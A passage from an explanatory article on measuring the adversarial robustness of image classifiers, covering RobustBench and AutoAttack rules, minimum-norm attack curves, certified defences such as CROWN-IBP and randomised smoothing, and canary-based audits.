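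Extra attack runs are almost useless if robust accuracy is taken from the worst single run. Suppose 40% of the images have adversarial examples and each run finds them for a random 80% of those images. Each run then gives about 68% accuracy, and on a large test set the worst of five runs gives about the same. If the runs are instead combined image by image, so that an image counts as robust only when all five fail on it, they catch almost all the vulnerable images and give the correct figure of 60%.

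### RobustBench's rules

The RobustBench leaderboard avoids some of these errors by running the same test on every model and restricting which models it accepts. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench*, a classifier has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image must not generally be zero, which excludes thermometer encoding.
- It must not make random choices when it classifies an image, which excludes ME-Net.
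- It must not run an optimisation when it classifies an image, which excludes Defense-GAN.

Each excluded type of defence needs a hand-designed attack to test it, so a fixed set of attacks would often overestimate its robustness. Croce and colleagues say that these defences usually hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. They accept that the conditions may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test.

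Anyone who submits a model must have a public paper describing it and give the organisers the weights, which can remain private. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified. If another attack lowers the accuracy further, the leaderboard shows that figure too.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set) after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of a k-Winners-Take-All network. Square Attack had lowered the network's accuracy by more than ten points, to 18.50%, and using 30 restarts lowered it to 7.40%. When they published their paper, this was the only model on the leaderboard with the warning.

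The flag would probably have caught the masked TRADES networks on CIFAR-100 too, since Square Attack caused most of the drop in their accuracy. It cannot catch a model that resists both Square Attack and the gradient attacks.

### Watching an attack step by step

Some researchers look for signs of masking in the path that PGD takes, as well as in its final result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether such signs are reliable. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and trained a small network in three ways. This was its accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts:

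| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded single PGD runs at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, which ended at average losses of 0.39 and 0.44. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness, because the networks' accuracy at ε = 0.2 differs by 60 points. The comparison is unfair, because at ε = 0.1, where Durgule recorded the curves, their accuracy differs by only about two points.

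Durgule measured the cosine between the gradients at successive steps of the attack, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if the two are at right angles. At the start of the attack, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The second network was much more robust at the larger budget, so steady gradients are not a sign of robustness.

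Durgule found that the step at which each image is first misclassified separated the networks best. This is partly true by definition, because accuracy under that run counts the images that survive the last step. The timing could still help a tester, since many failures in the last few steps would suggest that the attack needs more steps. But one small network on one simple dataset is weak evidence for a general rule. The study does support some caution about smooth loss plots like the ones that helped persuade a feature scattering reviewer.

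### Measuring every budget at once

A score at one budget can hide large differences at others. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots the whole curve of accuracy against the budget. It uses minimum-norm attacks. Like FAB, these attacks look for the smallest successful change to each image. If the smallest changes found for four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07, accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.015 and 25% at 0.05.

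They started with seven such attacks, some with restarts and target classes, and used a program to divide a fixed number of queries among them. A query here is one forward or backward pass through the network. The program repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the combined result most per query. It chose the attacks using 17 robust models, and the researchers then tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. They made versions with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

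With 12,000 queries, the new sets compare with AutoAttack as follows on the 13 test models:

| Distance | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget | Average advantage at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of the changes) | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

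At a standard budget, the new sets improved most on AutoAttack against an ImageNet model under ℓ2, where they reduced accuracy to 15.5% instead of 20.3%. For the usual ℓ∞ tests, AutoAttack was still slightly better and used at most 6,691 queries per image on average. The new sets are therefore most useful for other distances or other budgets.

Changing the budget can also change which defence ranks best. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied. Some movement is inevitable, because the ranking at a budget of zero is the ranking by clean accuracy, and robust models often have lower clean accuracy. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models swap places beyond the standard budget.

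Changing the distance measure had a larger effect. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first over the whole ℓ∞ curve had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks. It ranked 16th of 20 under ℓ2 and 14th under ℓ1.

Scionis and colleagues suggest that a developer can save time by first testing a new defence with 4,000 queries. More queries can only lower its curve, so they would reject the new defence if its curve already lies below an older defence's curve at 12,000 queries. This is sensible, but both curves are upper bounds, and a stronger attack might lower the older defence's curve too. The researchers acknowledge that all the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could win the comparison. Until someone adds other attacks to the pool, a tester still needs a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack.

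### Proofs in place of attacks

A certified defence comes with a way to prove that no allowed change to an image alters the model's answer. The model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with such a proof. This is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, while its accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

For one network that classifies handwritten digits, the proven minimum robust accuracy is close to the accuracy measured under attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its developers proved that no attack could lower its accuracy on the test images below 93.32%. Croce and Hein's attacks lowered it to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. The developers' own attack had lowered it only to 96.38%, so their proof was closer to the true figure than their test was.

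The network's developers used CROWN-IBP, which is based on interval bounds. The method passes a range of values for each pixel through the network, rather than a single image. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, then a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must produce a value between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for each logit. If the lowest possible value for the correct class is above the highest possible value for every other class, no image within the pixel ranges can change the answer.

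The ranges are often much wider than necessary. Suppose two units both copy x₁, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the interval method treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this grow from layer to layer, so the method can fail to certify an image that is robust. CROWN-IBP tightens the ranges with linear bounds and trains the network to keep them narrow.

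Exact methods don't have this problem, because they determine whether an adversarial example exists. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 units. RobustBench leaves out lower bounds on robust accuracy because they are often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification.

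### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided the need to analyse the network. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise has standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If the network gives the most common class with probability p_A and the next most common with probability p_B, no change with an ℓ2 length below

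R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof asks how quickly an attack could lower the 90% share. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the right answer on 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses most has a straight boundary at right angles to the move. Its share after the move is

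Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the area to the left of z. A change of length 0.5 reduces the share to about 61%, so the right class still wins, and a change of length 0.64 reduces it to 50%. Every other classifier with the same starting share does at least as well. The argument uses nothing else about the network, so it works for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible if p_A and p_B are all that is known.

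The guarantee is for ℓ2 changes and covers much less under the usual ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, the largest change within 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, far outside the radius of 0.64. That radius covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 2.9/255. For a radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.5, the network would have to give the same answer on about 99.97% of the noisy copies.

The probabilities also have to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the most common class, and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. They set p_B to 1 minus that bound. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

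This trade-off is clear in their ImageNet results, which use the best of several noise levels for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a graphics card of the time. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours. Answering without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, although the system gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by changing an image just enough to make the vote too close, so that the system gives no answer even though the most common class stays the same.

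A certificate also covers only the image it was computed for. Like any test accuracy, certified accuracy on a test set estimates the result on new images, but Carlini and colleagues stress that it proves nothing about them.

### What certification costs

Certification can still greatly reduce clean accuracy on colour photographs. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) trained the same medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 with several defences. Its clean accuracy was 84.22% with Mądry's method, 74.41% with randomised smoothing at σ = 0.25, and 35.94% with CROWN-IBP for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They trained these networks to try out a new test, not to achieve the best possible results, so better certified networks may exist.

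CROWN-IBP loses so much accuracy that the loss cancels the advantage of its guarantee. Its network classified 25.82% of images correctly in the standard robustness test, compared with 49.43% for Mądry's method under PGD at the same budget, and it misclassifies most ordinary images. Randomised smoothing loses much less accuracy, but it guarantees a smaller region, with an average ℓ2 radius of 0.455, and needs many passes through the network for each prediction.

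### Planting weak points

Robust accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could change the model's answer on the weakest images. Jung and Szyller try to create weak points by planting a few mislabelled images, called canaries, in the training data. The idea comes from privacy tests, in which researchers plant unusual records and check whether a model leaks them.

They first train a reference network on the original data. For each training image, m is the lead of the correct class's logit over that of the runner-up. They estimate how much of this lead an attack could leave:

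score = m − ε · (sum of the sizes of m's gradient entries)

If the lead is 2, the sizes add up to 100 and ε is 8/255, the score is 2 − 3.14 = −1.14, so the attack would probably succeed. The 1% of images with the lowest scores become canaries, and each gets the label of its runner-up class. After the defended network is trained on this data, 20-step PGD is used to try to restore the original labels of the canaries that the network has learned to label wrongly.

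With Mądry's method on CIFAR-10, the network learned 337 of the 500 canaries (67.40%). PGD restored the original label for 91.10% of these at a budget of 8/255, and for 61.13% at 4/255. A similar attack on ordinary images succeeded only 36.82% of the time. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss serious weaknesses.

That conclusion is too strong, because the two rates measure different things. A canary is a picture of a cat with the label "dog", surrounded by correctly labelled cats. A network that has learned what cats look like should be easy to push back to "cat", which would indicate good learning as much as weak robustness. The test also selects images near the decision boundary, so we should expect a high rate.

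Much of the difference in recovery rate between TRADES and Mądry's method comes from how many wrong labels each network memorised. PGD recovered similar numbers of canaries from the two networks, 315 for TRADES and 307 for Mądry's method. But the TRADES network had learned 490 of the 500 canaries, so its recovery rate was only 64.29%, which makes TRADES look far better than Mądry's method.

Canaries are easier to interpret as a test of certified defences, because one successful attack inside a certified radius would disprove the certificate. Jung and Szyller found no such attack against randomised smoothing or CROWN-IBP. Canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images, averaging 0.061 compared with 0.449 under randomised smoothing, and 0.009 compared with 0.046 under CROWN-IBP. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a radius of zero and so no guarantee. Attacking certified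 images is worthwhile even when the mathematics is sound, because an attacker can exploit rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic to break a certificate, according to earlier work that Jung and Szyller cite.
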